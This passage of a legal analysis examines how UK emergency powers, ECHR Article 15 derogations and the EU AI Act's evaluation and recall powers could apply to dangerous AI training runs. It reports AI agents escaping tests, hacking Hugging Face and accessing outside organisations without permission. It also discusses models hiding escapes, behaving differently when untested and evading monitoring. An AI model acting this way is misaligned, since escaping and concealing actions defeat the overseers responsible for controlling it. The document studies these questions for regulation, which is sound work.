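An order aimed at one developer would also raise the question of whether ministers should give the developer notice. A developer that knew an order was coming might copy its model to a foreign data centre, where British ministers could do little about it. This is a better reason for withholding notice than the Treasury had. Even so, ministers could first forbid the developer to move the model, then give it a few days to respond before ordering a shutdown, in case they had misunderstood the training run.

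The regulations can expire in fewer than 30 days. A ten-day pause to repeat the disputed test would be easier to justify than a full month, because ministers could say exactly what they expected to learn. A second order would be harder to defend if they had learned nothing from the first.

Compensation mainly affects whether an order strikes a fair balance. Section 22 allows ministers to confiscate property without paying for it, but they must still respect the right to property. The European Court of Human Rights often asks whether one person has had to bear an excessive burden for everyone else's benefit. Paying a developer for its idle computers would lighten that burden, but an order with no rational connection to the danger would still be disproportionate.

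A quick review of the order may matter more to a developer than compensation. The High Court took about seven months to rule on Bank Mellat's challenge, and Lord Sumption doubted that such a case could finish in under three months. The Supreme Court quashed the order against the bank more than two and a half years after it had expired. A 30-day ban on training could easily end before any judge had examined the evidence, and the company may struggle to prove its losses afterwards. Ministers could solve much of this problem by creating a tribunal that had to hear a developer's challenge within a few days.

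They could also issue licences for runs that posed little danger. In the Shvidler case, the government could license spending on basic needs, and Blackstone Chambers noted that the majority regarded this system as a "safety valve". A ban on large runs would be easier to defend if a developer training a weather model could get permission to continue.

### When development continues abroad

A developer could object that a halt in Britain achieves little if companies elsewhere carry on, and could quote the government, which used this argument against a kill switch. If a rival in Texas will train a similar system next month, the halt makes the British company lose time and money but hardly makes the world safer.

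The objection will rarely disprove a rational connection. Lord Reed held that a measure need only further its aim to some extent, citing a ban on cigarette vending machines. The Court of Appeal upheld that ban in 2011 although smokers could still buy cigarettes over the counter. The majority in Bank Mellat disagreed with him about the Iranian bank, but did not say that the Treasury's order lacked a rational connection with its aim.

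The reason a measure is incomplete also matters. The Treasury could have restricted comparable banks but did not. British ministers cannot close a data centre in Texas, so leaving it open is not an arbitrary choice. If they shut down the Welsh data centre but let a similar training run continue in Scotland, their order would be open to the same objection as the Treasury's.

The developer's argument is stronger on the fair balance, where the size of the contribution counts. In the Shvidler case, ministers could point to sanctions by many allied countries, but if Britain halted training alone, they would have no foreign measures to point to. Ministers could say that a British halt might persuade other governments to follow, but relying mainly on this argument would be risky because sanctions are meant to put pressure on others, whereas emergency regulations must prevent, control or mitigate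 some aspect or effect of the emergency.

The best reply depends on what ministers are trying to prevent. If they fear that the system in Wales will escape and attack British hospitals, stopping that training run removes a real danger, whatever happens in Texas. If they fear a worldwide race in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, a month's halt in one country may have almost no effect, and the developer might move its work abroad. The objection is weaker against the reporting order than against either halt, because British ministers would still learn what was happening in Britain.

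## A threat to the life of the nation under Article 15 of the European Convention

Ministers could defend most orders against a training run as proportionate restrictions on property, without derogating from the Convention. They would need Article 15 for harsher measures, such as detaining people without charge.

The Article 15 test has two main parts. There must be a "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and the measures taken must be "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", that is, by its pressing needs. The European Court of Human Rights has never had to interpret "war", since serious violence short of war is likely to count as a public emergency. Disputes over the first part are therefore nearly always about whether there is a public emergency.

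### The definition and its four criteria

In *Lawless v Ireland (No 3)* (1961), one of its earliest judgments, the Court defined a public emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency" that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". The Irish government had derogated in July 1957 so that it could detain suspected members of the IRA, an illegal armed group, without trial. It held Lawless until December.

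Ireland met this test because of several facts taken together. A secret army was using violence in Ireland and operating across the border, and terrorist activity had risen steadily since the autumn of 1956. Ireland met the test while its public institutions were still working more or less normally, so a government does not have to wait until organised life breaks down. But people were already dying, and a fatal ambush near the border came only days before the emergency powers took effect.

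Most of the detail in the test comes from the Greek case. In April 1967 a group of colonels seized power in Greece, suspended some constitutional rights and notified the Council of Europe under Article 15. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against them. The European Commission of Human Rights examined it. This was a Council of Europe body, since abolished, and had nothing to do with the EU's Commission. In its 1969 report it set out four criteria:

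1. The emergency must be actual or imminent.
2. It must affect the whole nation.
3. It must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life.
4. It must be exceptional, in that the restrictions the Convention ordinarily permits for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

The last criterion could decide an AI case. If a proportionate order can stop a dangerous training run, ordinary restrictions are adequate and ministers have no ground for derogating.

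The requirement of imminence may be older than the Greek case. The French wording of the Lawless definition already describes the danger as "imminent" (European Court of Human Rights, *Guide sur l'article 15 de la Convention européenne des droits de l'homme*, August 2025 edition), though the English wording does not.

The Court has since relaxed parts of the test. It accepted emergencies in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey, so a crisis in one region can threaten the life of the nation. The Northern Irish emergency lasted for decades. The Court has never required an emergency to be temporary, although a long one may make a measure harder to justify. A danger from AI could therefore count as an emergency even if it lasted as long as companies kept building more capable systems.

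### The Belmarsh case

The leading case on predicted harm arose from the British government's response to al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001. The government believed that some foreign nationals living in the UK were supporting al-Qaeda and might help it to attack Britain. It could not deport some of them because they risked torture or other ill-treatment in their home countries, and it could not detain them indefinitely without breaching the right to liberty. It therefore derogated from that right, and in two weeks Parliament passed a bill that let ministers detain foreign suspects without trial.

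The government detained 16 people, some of them in London's Belmarsh prison, so the case is usually called the Belmarsh case. Al-Qaeda had not attacked the UK, and in October 2001 a minister had told MPs that the government had no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to the country.

Seven detainees challenged the derogation before the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that can hear secret evidence. The commission found that the public evidence alone established an emergency and the secret evidence confirmed it. On 16 December 2004 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld that finding by eight votes to one, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). Two of the eight judges agreed only with considerable hesitation.

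The majority gave the government considerable latitude in deciding whether there was a threat to the life of the nation, because they regarded this as essentially a political judgement that courts were poorly equipped to review except in the clearest cases (the Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention*).

Lord Hope thought the emergency was the threat itself, which already existed although the attacks were not yet imminent. This is close to the situation reading of "about to occur" in the Civil Contingencies Act. He also recognised that terrorists would probably strike without warning, so there might never be a point when anyone could call an attack imminent.

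Lord Hoffmann, who dissented, accepted that there was credible evidence of a serious terrorist threat, but he did not think it threatened the life of the nation. He reasoned that terrorists could kill many people without endangering "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". In his view, the real danger to the nation's life came from detention laws like this one, not from terrorism.

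Lord Hoffmann's test would exclude many AI disasters. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week could kill people and still leave Parliament, the courts and the police in place. But an AI system that people could no longer control, and that could disable or take over the institutions of government, would meet even this test. Ministers who relied on loss of control would find it harder to show that the harm was likely or imminent than that it was severe enough.

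### Why the detention power failed

The government also argued that ministers and Parliament, not judges, should decide what response the emergency required. The majority rejected this, and Lord Bingham pointed out that Parliament had given the courts the task of reviewing derogations when it passed the Human Rights Act.

On that review, the detention power did not fit the danger. It applied only to foreigners, although British citizens were also suspects and the evidence suggested that more than a thousand people from the UK had attended training camps in Afghanistan. It let detainees go free if they left the country, and two did, one to Morocco and one to France. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why a government would let a dangerous terrorist continue his work from a country as close as France. The wording could also cover people whose suspected links were with groups outside the stated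 emergency.

Bail under strict conditions was also available as a milder measure. One detainee released on bail had to wear an electronic tag, go without a computer or mobile phone, and telephone a security company five times a day. Lord Bingham thought such conditions would effectively stop a suspect from helping terrorists.

The House of Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with Convention rights. It could not strike down the Act, so the government held most of the detainees for almost three more months. Parliament then replaced detention with control orders, which applied to both British and foreign suspects.

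A government could make the same mistake with AI. If it detained only the foreign engineers at a British laboratory, it would have to explain why their British colleagues, who knew how to continue the same training run, were less dangerous. It would also make little sense to let the foreign engineers go home if they could resume the work there.

### What "imminent" means in Strasbourg

Eleven of the detainees took their case to Strasbourg, where the British government, unusually, argued that its own highest court had been wrong. The detainees replied that there had been no emergency. They said the danger was neither actual nor imminent, that it was not temporary, and that no other Convention state had derogated because of al-Qaeda.

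The European Court of Human Rights agreed with the government that there was an emergency. It held that the authorities could reasonably fear an "imminent" attack, meaning that terrorists might strike without warning at any time. A state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before it acts. The Court looked mainly at the facts known when the government derogated, but it could also consider later events. It noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be real.

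Other states had not derogated, but this did not change the result, because each government had to assess the danger to its own people. The Court said that in earlier cases it had accepted emergencies that did not endanger state institutions to the extent Lord Hoffmann's test required.

The Court nevertheless agreed with the House of Lords that the detention power was disproportionate. It said it would depart from a national supreme court's judgment on such a point only if that court had misread Article 15 or been manifestly unreasonable. It also rejected the argument, for which the government had produced no evidence, that detaining British Muslims would have driven more people towards extremism. Nine of the eleven detainees won on the right to liberty. The Court awarded much less compensation than usual. One of its reasons, quoted in the ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009),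 was that the government had devised the scheme in good faith.

This judgment is the best authority for a government that wants to derogate on the strength of a forecast, but it applies less well to AI than to terrorism. The Court treats a terrorist attack that could happen tomorrow as imminent even if it never happens, but an AI system cannot escape before someone has built it. If scientists expect the training run in Wales to produce a dangerous system in its tenth week, ministers would have to persuade a court that ten weeks was close enough. They would have a much better case if a developer were already running a system that it could not reliably control.

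The disagreement in the Belmarsh case was also narrower than the one over AI. Al-Qaeda had just killed several thousand people, and every national judge accepted that the danger was credible, though Lord Hoffmann differed from the others over how grave it was. With AI, experts disagree about whether the dangerous system can exist at all, and about whether it would arrive this year or in fifteen years. The Court has neither accepted nor rejected an emergency on evidence of that kind.

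A danger's foreign origin would be less of an obstacle. In 2003 the Special Immigration Appeals Commission held that attacks on Britain's allies could create a risk to Britain, because countries facing a global threat depend on one another. A government might make the same argument about a foreign AI laboratory. But the Strasbourg judgment relied on attacks planned against the UK itself, so it does not settle the point.

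### Greece and Armenia

A government can fail to establish that there was an emergency, despite its margin of appreciation. In the Greek case, the colonels argued that the European Commission of Human Rights had no power to review how a revolutionary government kept itself in office. The Commission did so anyway and found that the emergency they had claimed did not exist (European Court of Human Rights, *Derogation in time of emergency*, 2022).

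The Armenian case is harder to set aside than the Greek case, which for more than forty years a judge could regard as a special one about a dictatorship. After a disputed presidential election in February 2008, protesters camped in central Yerevan, the capital. On 1 March the police cleared the camp, and ten people died in clashes later that day. The president declared a 20-day state of emergency, banned demonstrations and restricted media reports on domestic politics to official information. An opposition newspaper that could not publish took the case to Strasbourg.

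In *Case of Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the government had faced a serious public order situation, but held that it had not convincingly shown an emergency threatening the life of the nation. Rioters had burned or smashed about 100 vehicles and looted shops, and a parliamentary inquiry had called the state of emergency the only way out. The newspaper that brought the case did not explicitly dispute that there had been an emergency. However, the main crowd of several thousand seemed to have stayed peaceful while small groups committed the violence in nearby streets. There was no evidence that the protesters had used firearms or caused any of the deaths, and heavy-handed policing may have made matters worse.

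The judges also noted that apparently no Armenian court had examined whether the emergency was necessary. In the Belmarsh case, three national courts had done so, and one had heard the secret evidence. This difference would matter a great deal for AI, because much of the evidence would be a company's confidential records. A government that withheld those records from every judge would be relying on its own word, as Armenia did. If a government showed them to a court that could question witnesses in private, the Strasbourg court would probably give the national finding significant weight.

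Armenia lost because the evidence did not support its account of past events, so the case does not show that the Court now expects proof of a coming catastrophe. The dispute was about who had carried weapons and who had attacked whom, which evidence can establish after the fact. Nobody can check a forecast about an unbuilt AI system in that way, so a court would have to look at how carefully the government had tested and reasoned.

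### What the situation strictly requires

If there is an emergency, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the measure was strictly required, which is a demanding form of proportionality. The Court considers, among other things, whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether the measure was a genuine response to the emergency, whether there were safeguards against abuse and whether the state kept the need for the measure under review.

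The test can become stricter as an emergency loses intensity, because the reasons for derogating weaken. The Court accepts that a state in the middle of a crisis cannot provide every safeguard at once and may add some later. A government that detained somebody in the first week of an AI emergency might therefore be able to justify a brief procedure that would be indefensible six months later.

The measure must also serve the purpose for which the state derogated. In November 2015 France derogated after terrorist attacks in Paris, to prevent further attacks. The next day the interior minister used the emergency law against two brothers, Cédric and Joël Domenjoud, because of fears of violence at the coming climate summit. According to Lexploria, a legal research service, they had to stay at home from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. and report to the police three times a day until 12 December.

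The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of movement in Joël's case but not in Cédric's (*Judgment concerning France*, 2024). The French authorities had made no detailed individual assessment of Joël's conduct, and the government could not show that his curfew was connected to fighting terrorism. The Court accepted that France faced a real emergency, but the derogation did not cover the curfew.

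A British government that derogated because an AI system was attacking hospitals could not use that derogation to impose a curfew on people campaigning against data centres. It also could not rely on a derogation made for an earlier emergency. A derogation does not cover measures outside the territory to which it applies, so the government could not use a notice that named only Wales to detain an engineer in London.

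A state usually notifies the Secretary General of the Council of Europe by sending a letter with copies of the emergency laws. The Secretary General then passes the information on to the other Convention states. The state may act first and notify afterwards. In the Lawless case a delay of twelve days was acceptable, but delays of three and four months in other cases were too long. Article 15 does not apply if a state gives no official and public notice.

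This duty to give reasons might be awkward in an AI emergency, since the reasons could include details that would help somebody copy a dangerous training method. But the notice does not have to contain all the evidence. Britain's notice of December 2001 described the threat in a few general paragraphs and left the intelligence for the national courts to examine. A government could not keep the emergency itself secret, however, and publicly stating that AI threatened the life of the nation would have large political and financial effects.

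### Which AI measures would need a derogation

| Measure | Main right affected | Would ministers have to derogate? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run or closing a data centre | Property | Probably not |
| Forbidding a developer to publish a model or a research method | Freedom of expression | Probably not, if the ban is narrow |
| Ordering engineers to stay at home overnight | Private life, and liberty if the order is very strict | Probably not |
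| Detaining engineers without charge so that they cannot continue the work | Liberty | Yes |
| Barring a developer from challenging an order in court | Fair hearing | Probably, and it might not be enough |
| Punishing people for a training run that was lawful at the time | No punishment without law | They could not, because no state can derogate from this right |

Article 10 of the Convention already allows proportionate restrictions on freedom of expression for national security and public safety, so restricting a newspaper, as in the Armenian dispute, does not necessarily require a derogation. A ban on releasing one dangerous model, or on describing how to build it, could be such a restriction. A ban on reporting anything about AI except official statements would be very hard to defend, with or without a derogation. The Court has said that a state must not use an emergency as a pretext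 for limiting political debate.

The right to liberty has a closed list of exceptions. In the Belmarsh case the government argued that judges should balance a suspect's liberty against the public's safety, but the Court rejected that argument. A detention that falls outside the listed exceptions requires a valid derogation, however great the danger.

Ministers might rarely need a derogation to detain someone. They could make it an offence to continue a prohibited training run, and Article 5 would then allow the police to arrest an engineer whom they reasonably suspected of committing it. Derogation would matter for someone who had broken no law but might do great harm, such as an engineer who had memorised a dangerous method and planned to take it abroad. Ministers would still have to explain why a curfew or a travel ban was not enough.

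Overnight curfews do not normally amount to detention. In *Domenjoud c. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights treated Joël Domenjoud's curfew as a restriction on movement rather than a deprivation of liberty, given its length, its effects and how the authorities had applied it. A separate protocol to the Convention protects freedom of movement, but the UK has never ratified it. A British curfew on a few engineers that interfered proportionately with their private lives would therefore need a derogation only if it was strict enough to count as detention.

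Ministers should be most wary of removing access to the courts. After an attempted coup in 2016, Turkey used an emergency decree to dismiss public employees through a simplified procedure. The Court was prepared to accept the procedure, but not the Turkish courts' failure to seriously examine one man's arguments when he challenged his dismissal. Turkey's derogation did not excuse this. The Court said that even in an emergency, a state cannot freely remove a whole range of civil claims from the courts. A fast hearing with some secret evidence would be much safer than no hearing.

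### Covid-19 and the case for derogating

The Covid-19 pandemic comes closest to showing how states use Article 15 when they face the same danger. In March and April 2020, ten states derogated: Latvia, Romania, Armenia, Moldova, Estonia, Georgia, Albania, North Macedonia, Serbia and San Marino. The UK did not, although it also confined most people to their homes. Romania ended its derogation after two months, while Georgia sent a further notice in January 2022.

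Romania's derogation was unnecessary in at least one case. A man named Terheş complained that the lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. In 2021 the Court held that the right to liberty did not apply, so it had no reason to examine the derogation. Romania had derogated from the right to freedom of movement, which did not bind the UK, so the British decision is weaker evidence than it looks that a government can impose a lockdown without derogating from the Convention.

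Legal scholars disagreed about whether derogating was the more responsible choice. Alan Greene argued in 2020 that states should derogate, because a derogation marks extreme powers as exceptional and separates them from normal law. If courts instead interpret ordinary rights loosely enough to permit a national lockdown, the weaker protection may outlast the emergency. Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou doubted that derogations were necessary, since the Convention's ordinary rules are flexible enough for a pandemic. Governments may also treat a derogation as permission to do more than they need to.

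The Belmarsh case partly supports that fear. Detaining most of the suspects without a derogation would plainly have been unlawful from the start. Under the derogation, the government held some of them for more than three years, which the courts' later judgments could not undo. But the derogation also required the government to explain publicly why it was acting, and gave the detainees a specific claim to challenge.

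Greene's argument is strongest for measures that affect everyone's basic freedoms, and much weaker for a halt to AI training. States routinely restrict property, so a court that upheld a 30-day ban on large training runs would hardly lower the standard. If ministers derogated, they would gain little legal protection and would have to prove that AI threatened the life of the nation, which is far more than an ordinary property case requires.

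## Systemic risk and the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can act against an AI model without an emergency or threat to the life of a nation. Its main test is whether the model carries a "systemic risk". It can question a company on almost no evidence, but it needs much more to demand changes to a model. A harder question is whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

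The Act's current text dates from 27 July 2026 and includes amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment but, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### The definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A danger that an ordinary search engine creates just as easily would not count. Because the standard depends on the most advanced models, an older model may no longer meet it once a better one appears, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. This happens sooner if AI progress accelerates.

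The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. On a strict reading, even a threat to public health counts only if it significantly affects the market. This requirement should rarely exclude such a threat, since anything that endangered health across Europe would also disrupt trade. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from March 2025, describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm.

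Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on its model to their customers. A provider could argue that a model used only by the provider's own staff has no such chain. The Commission could reply that the risk need only be able to spread, for example if the model is released or escapes. A flawed model might also pass its flaws on to the models it helps to build.

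Faster AI progress fits the Act better as a source of risk than as a harm, since it is not among the harms the Act lists. A company that automates its research may build a system before learning how to control it. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources", so an assessment that ignored the automation of the provider's own research would be incomplete.

### Which models count

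Article 51 applies the extra rules to any model with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to do this many. In its answers of March 2025, the Commission estimated that such training costs tens of millions of euros.

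A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to persuade the Commission. Under the two emergency laws, by contrast, the government has to justify itself from the start.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and it gets worse as research speeds up. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today would take only 10^25 in two years. Soon afterwards, a company could train an equally capable model without triggering the presumption.

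Under the Act, a model below the threshold still counts as posing systemic risk if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as its number of users and the tools it can use. The Commission can change the threshold too. But these measures depend on someone noticing the model, whereas a company whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission.

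### Automated research in the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four main duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how they can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories by May 2026, while Meta had refused to sign, according to Christoph.

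The Code names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It mentions self-improvement, and AI that creates or improves other AI models on its own, as possible causes of loss of control. It also lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a capability that can give rise to systemic risk.

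Signatories must therefore consider automated AI research, but the Code does not treat it as a fifth risk with its own limit. A company could report that AI does most of its research and still conclude that the risk of losing control is acceptable.

Two other promises in the Code matter for acceleration. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk reached by any of their existing models, and explain their assumptions. The AI Office can then compare a company's forecast with what happens. Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks to be acceptable. This would cover training runs as well as releases, though the company makes the judgement itself.

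A provider can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but signing the Code does not create a presumption of compliance. A provider that breaks a promise in the Code does not automatically breach the Act, because the Commission would still have to connect the promise to one of the duties in Article 55.

### Models that have not left the laboratory

The argument that the Act does not cover unreleased models is based on its wording. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes them while they are used for research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)).

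Several of the Act's duties make little sense on that view. A company may have to notify the Commission before training ends, because it plans its computing power in advance. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's "development". The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

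The two sets of provisions are consistent if the early duties apply only to models that a company intends to put on the EU market, which is roughly how the Commission explained them in March 2025. But this reading would leave a large gap, because a company could say that it had no plans to release its best research model, or had not yet decided.

The gap is smaller if the internal model is a version of one already on sale, because the Commission says that different stages of a model's development do not make different models. If a company releases a model and then keeps training it for its own engineers, the internal version is probably still covered, but a successor trained from scratch would be a new model.

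The best argument that the Act covers an AI system that does research is that the Act can apply to models used only inside the company that built them. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even if only for the provider's own use in the EU. The recital exempts some purely internal uses, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Engineers who rely on a model every day to write training code are using it, even if the company calls it experimental.

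This argument has two weaknesses. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but cannot override its articles, and the company must itself use the model in the EU. The Commission has a reasonable case if engineers in Dublin or Paris work with the unreleased model, but a very poor one if only engineers in San Francisco do.

A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. But the Act treats product-oriented research separately. Most AI companies want their research models to improve something they sell, so the exemption would suit a university better than a company like OpenAI.

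### Escaped models and national security

The dispute became practical last summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

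The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it does not easily fit the Act's wording. A company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of business, and nobody supplied the OpenAI agent to Hugging Face. The research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase means deliberately testing a system for its intended purpose. Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say an escaped agent had been put into service.

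The Commission may have a simpler argument in the OpenAI case. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two models involved was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not rely on an exemption for testing before release, and the Commission would not have to argue that the escape changed anything.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on models still in testing. He described the AI Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market. Product laws work well for goods such as toasters, which can hardly hurt the public before the manufacturer ships them, but an AI agent with internet access can cause harm before its release.

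The Act also leaves member states' responsibility for national security untouched and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption refers to "systems", so a general-purpose model would not be exempt merely because an army also used it. A model built only for a defence ministry would probably be exempt. A company could not claim the exemption on the ground that its model endangered security, since harm to public security is part of the definition of systemic risk.

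| Model | Does the Act cover it before release? |
|---|---|
| A new model that the developer plans to sell in the EU | Probably, at least for notification and risk assessment |
| An internal version of a model already sold in the EU | Probably, if both come from the same main training run |
| A new model that staff in the EU use for AI research | Arguable, mainly because of recital 97 |
| A new model that only staff outside the EU use, with no planned release | Probably not |
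| A model built only for a defence ministry | Probably not |

### From a first warning to an evaluation

| Step | What the Act requires | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, Article 90 | The scientific panel has "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | The Commission may use its powers to look into it |
| Information request, Article 91 | The information is necessary to assess whether the provider complies | Documents and answers |
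| Evaluation, Article 92 | The information is not enough to judge compliance, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model |
| Mitigation, Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" | A request to reduce the risk |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93(1)(c) | The request is "necessary and appropriate" | A request to limit or end the model's availability in the EU |

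The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring and recursive self-improvement, according to the Commission. As far as is publicly known, the panel has not yet issued an alert.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, but the panel must suspect something fairly definite. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires an alert to set out the relevant facts and reasons and to give a contact at the provider concerned. A worrying trend across the industry would not be enough without a link to a particular model. Two credible but unconfirmed reports that one model had tried to copy itself out of its test environment could meet the standard.

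Under Article 91, the Commission can request information without waiting for an alert or suspecting any danger. It can ask for the documents that providers must keep, and for anything else it needs to check that they comply. A request is therefore the natural first response to disputed evidence of acceleration. A company could refuse to discuss a model that it considered outside the Act, but it would risk a fine if the EU courts disagreed.

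An evaluation is more intrusive, though the Act still does not require proof of danger. *Article 92* lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert from the panel, so an alert is not required. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details this access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, for access to the computers that run it, and for everything the provider's own employees can use. It may also need to change the model's internal state during a test, for example to see whether the model behaves differently when it seems not to detect that it is being tested. The provider must not impose technical limits that would seriously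 impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make the provider turn off logs that record what the evaluators do.

That last power is useful because a company that saw the test questions could train its next model to pass them. But all access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not use a question about copyright to justify searching the company's research plans. The Commission must also state the technical conditions and the deadline in a formal decision.

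### What makes a concern serious and substantiated

The Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A "concern" is less than a finding that harm will happen. "Serious" most naturally refers to the gravity of the harm, and "substantiated" means that the concern must rest on evidence about the model.

Suppose that, in an evaluation, a model escapes from a simulated laboratory in 9 of 200 attempts and hides each escape. The concern about loss of control is then plainly substantiated, although experts could still argue about whether the model would do the same in a real laboratory. If instead the model solves every test so easily that the evaluators cannot tell what its limits are, they have shown that the tests are too easy. It is much less clear that they have substantiated a concern about loss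 of control, and the Commission would do better to run harder tests first.

Evidence that AI is accelerating AI development could support a concern but would not be enough to establish it. If a model can already evade weak monitoring, and the company's records show that AI is quickly improving the model's successor, the Commission has a stronger reason to act before the next version arrives. Without evidence of evasion, the records show only that a more capable model is coming.

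Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but curiously omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a provider has assessed its risks badly, the Commission can fine it for the breach, but can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern.

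### Two readings of the recall power

On a literal reading, the Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall by showing only that the measure is necessary and appropriate, without an evaluation or a serious and substantiated concern.

There are practical reasons for reading the Act this way. An evaluation may take weeks, while a model that is attacking hospitals needs to be taken off the market immediately. A provider could obstruct an evaluation to avoid a recall. A recall also need not concern systemic risk, since the Commission might want to withdraw a model whose provider persistently refused to document it.

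The other reading treats the measures as a series of increasingly severe steps. It would be strange if the Commission needed more evidence to ask for an extra safeguard than to remove the model from 27 countries. "Necessary" suggests that milder measures have failed or would fail, and the Commission usually cannot know that before it has evaluated the model. Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate in sequence. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (AFP, reported in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

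The literal reading is probably right about procedure, because the legislators attached the condition to one line and left it out of the next. The ladder reading is closer to right about evidence, because EU law requires proportionality whether or not an article mentions it, and the Commission would therefore need strong grounds for a recall on either reading. Those grounds could come from an incident report, a whistleblower or the company's own tests instead of an evaluation. How much uncertainty the EU courts would tolerate depends on their case law on precaution.

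For anyone worried about acceleration, the recall power has a more basic limit because it concerns only the market. A developer that withdrew its model from Europe could still use it in California to build the next one. Mitigation measures may be more useful because they can apply to how the company runs the model internally. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that these might include limits on internet access until the provider has fixed a safety problem. He also warned that providers can respond to a restriction by saying they have shut the model down and moved to another.

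### Whether a request is binding

Although the Act uses the word "request" for these measures, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with them. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refusing access to a model.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million. A new laboratory with rich investors and few sales might accept a fine of that size in order to continue, but most established companies would not.

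A request is therefore binding in practice on any provider that wants to keep doing business in the EU. But the Commission cannot itself switch off a model, and a company with no EU business or assets could ignore the fine. A laboratory that has decided not to release its strongest models has the least incentive to comply.

Before most of these steps, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion of the model and its safeguards. A provider of a systemic-risk model can use the dialogue to offer commitments. The Commission can make these legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

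Commitments might also avoid the dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models. In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice accepted that companies may offer commitments that go beyond what the Commission could have imposed. If the courts applied the same principle to the AI Act, a developer could agree to let the AI Office inspect its internal models without conceding that the Act covered them. It would agree mainly to end an investigation into models that the Act clearly covers.

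### Procedural rights and interim measures

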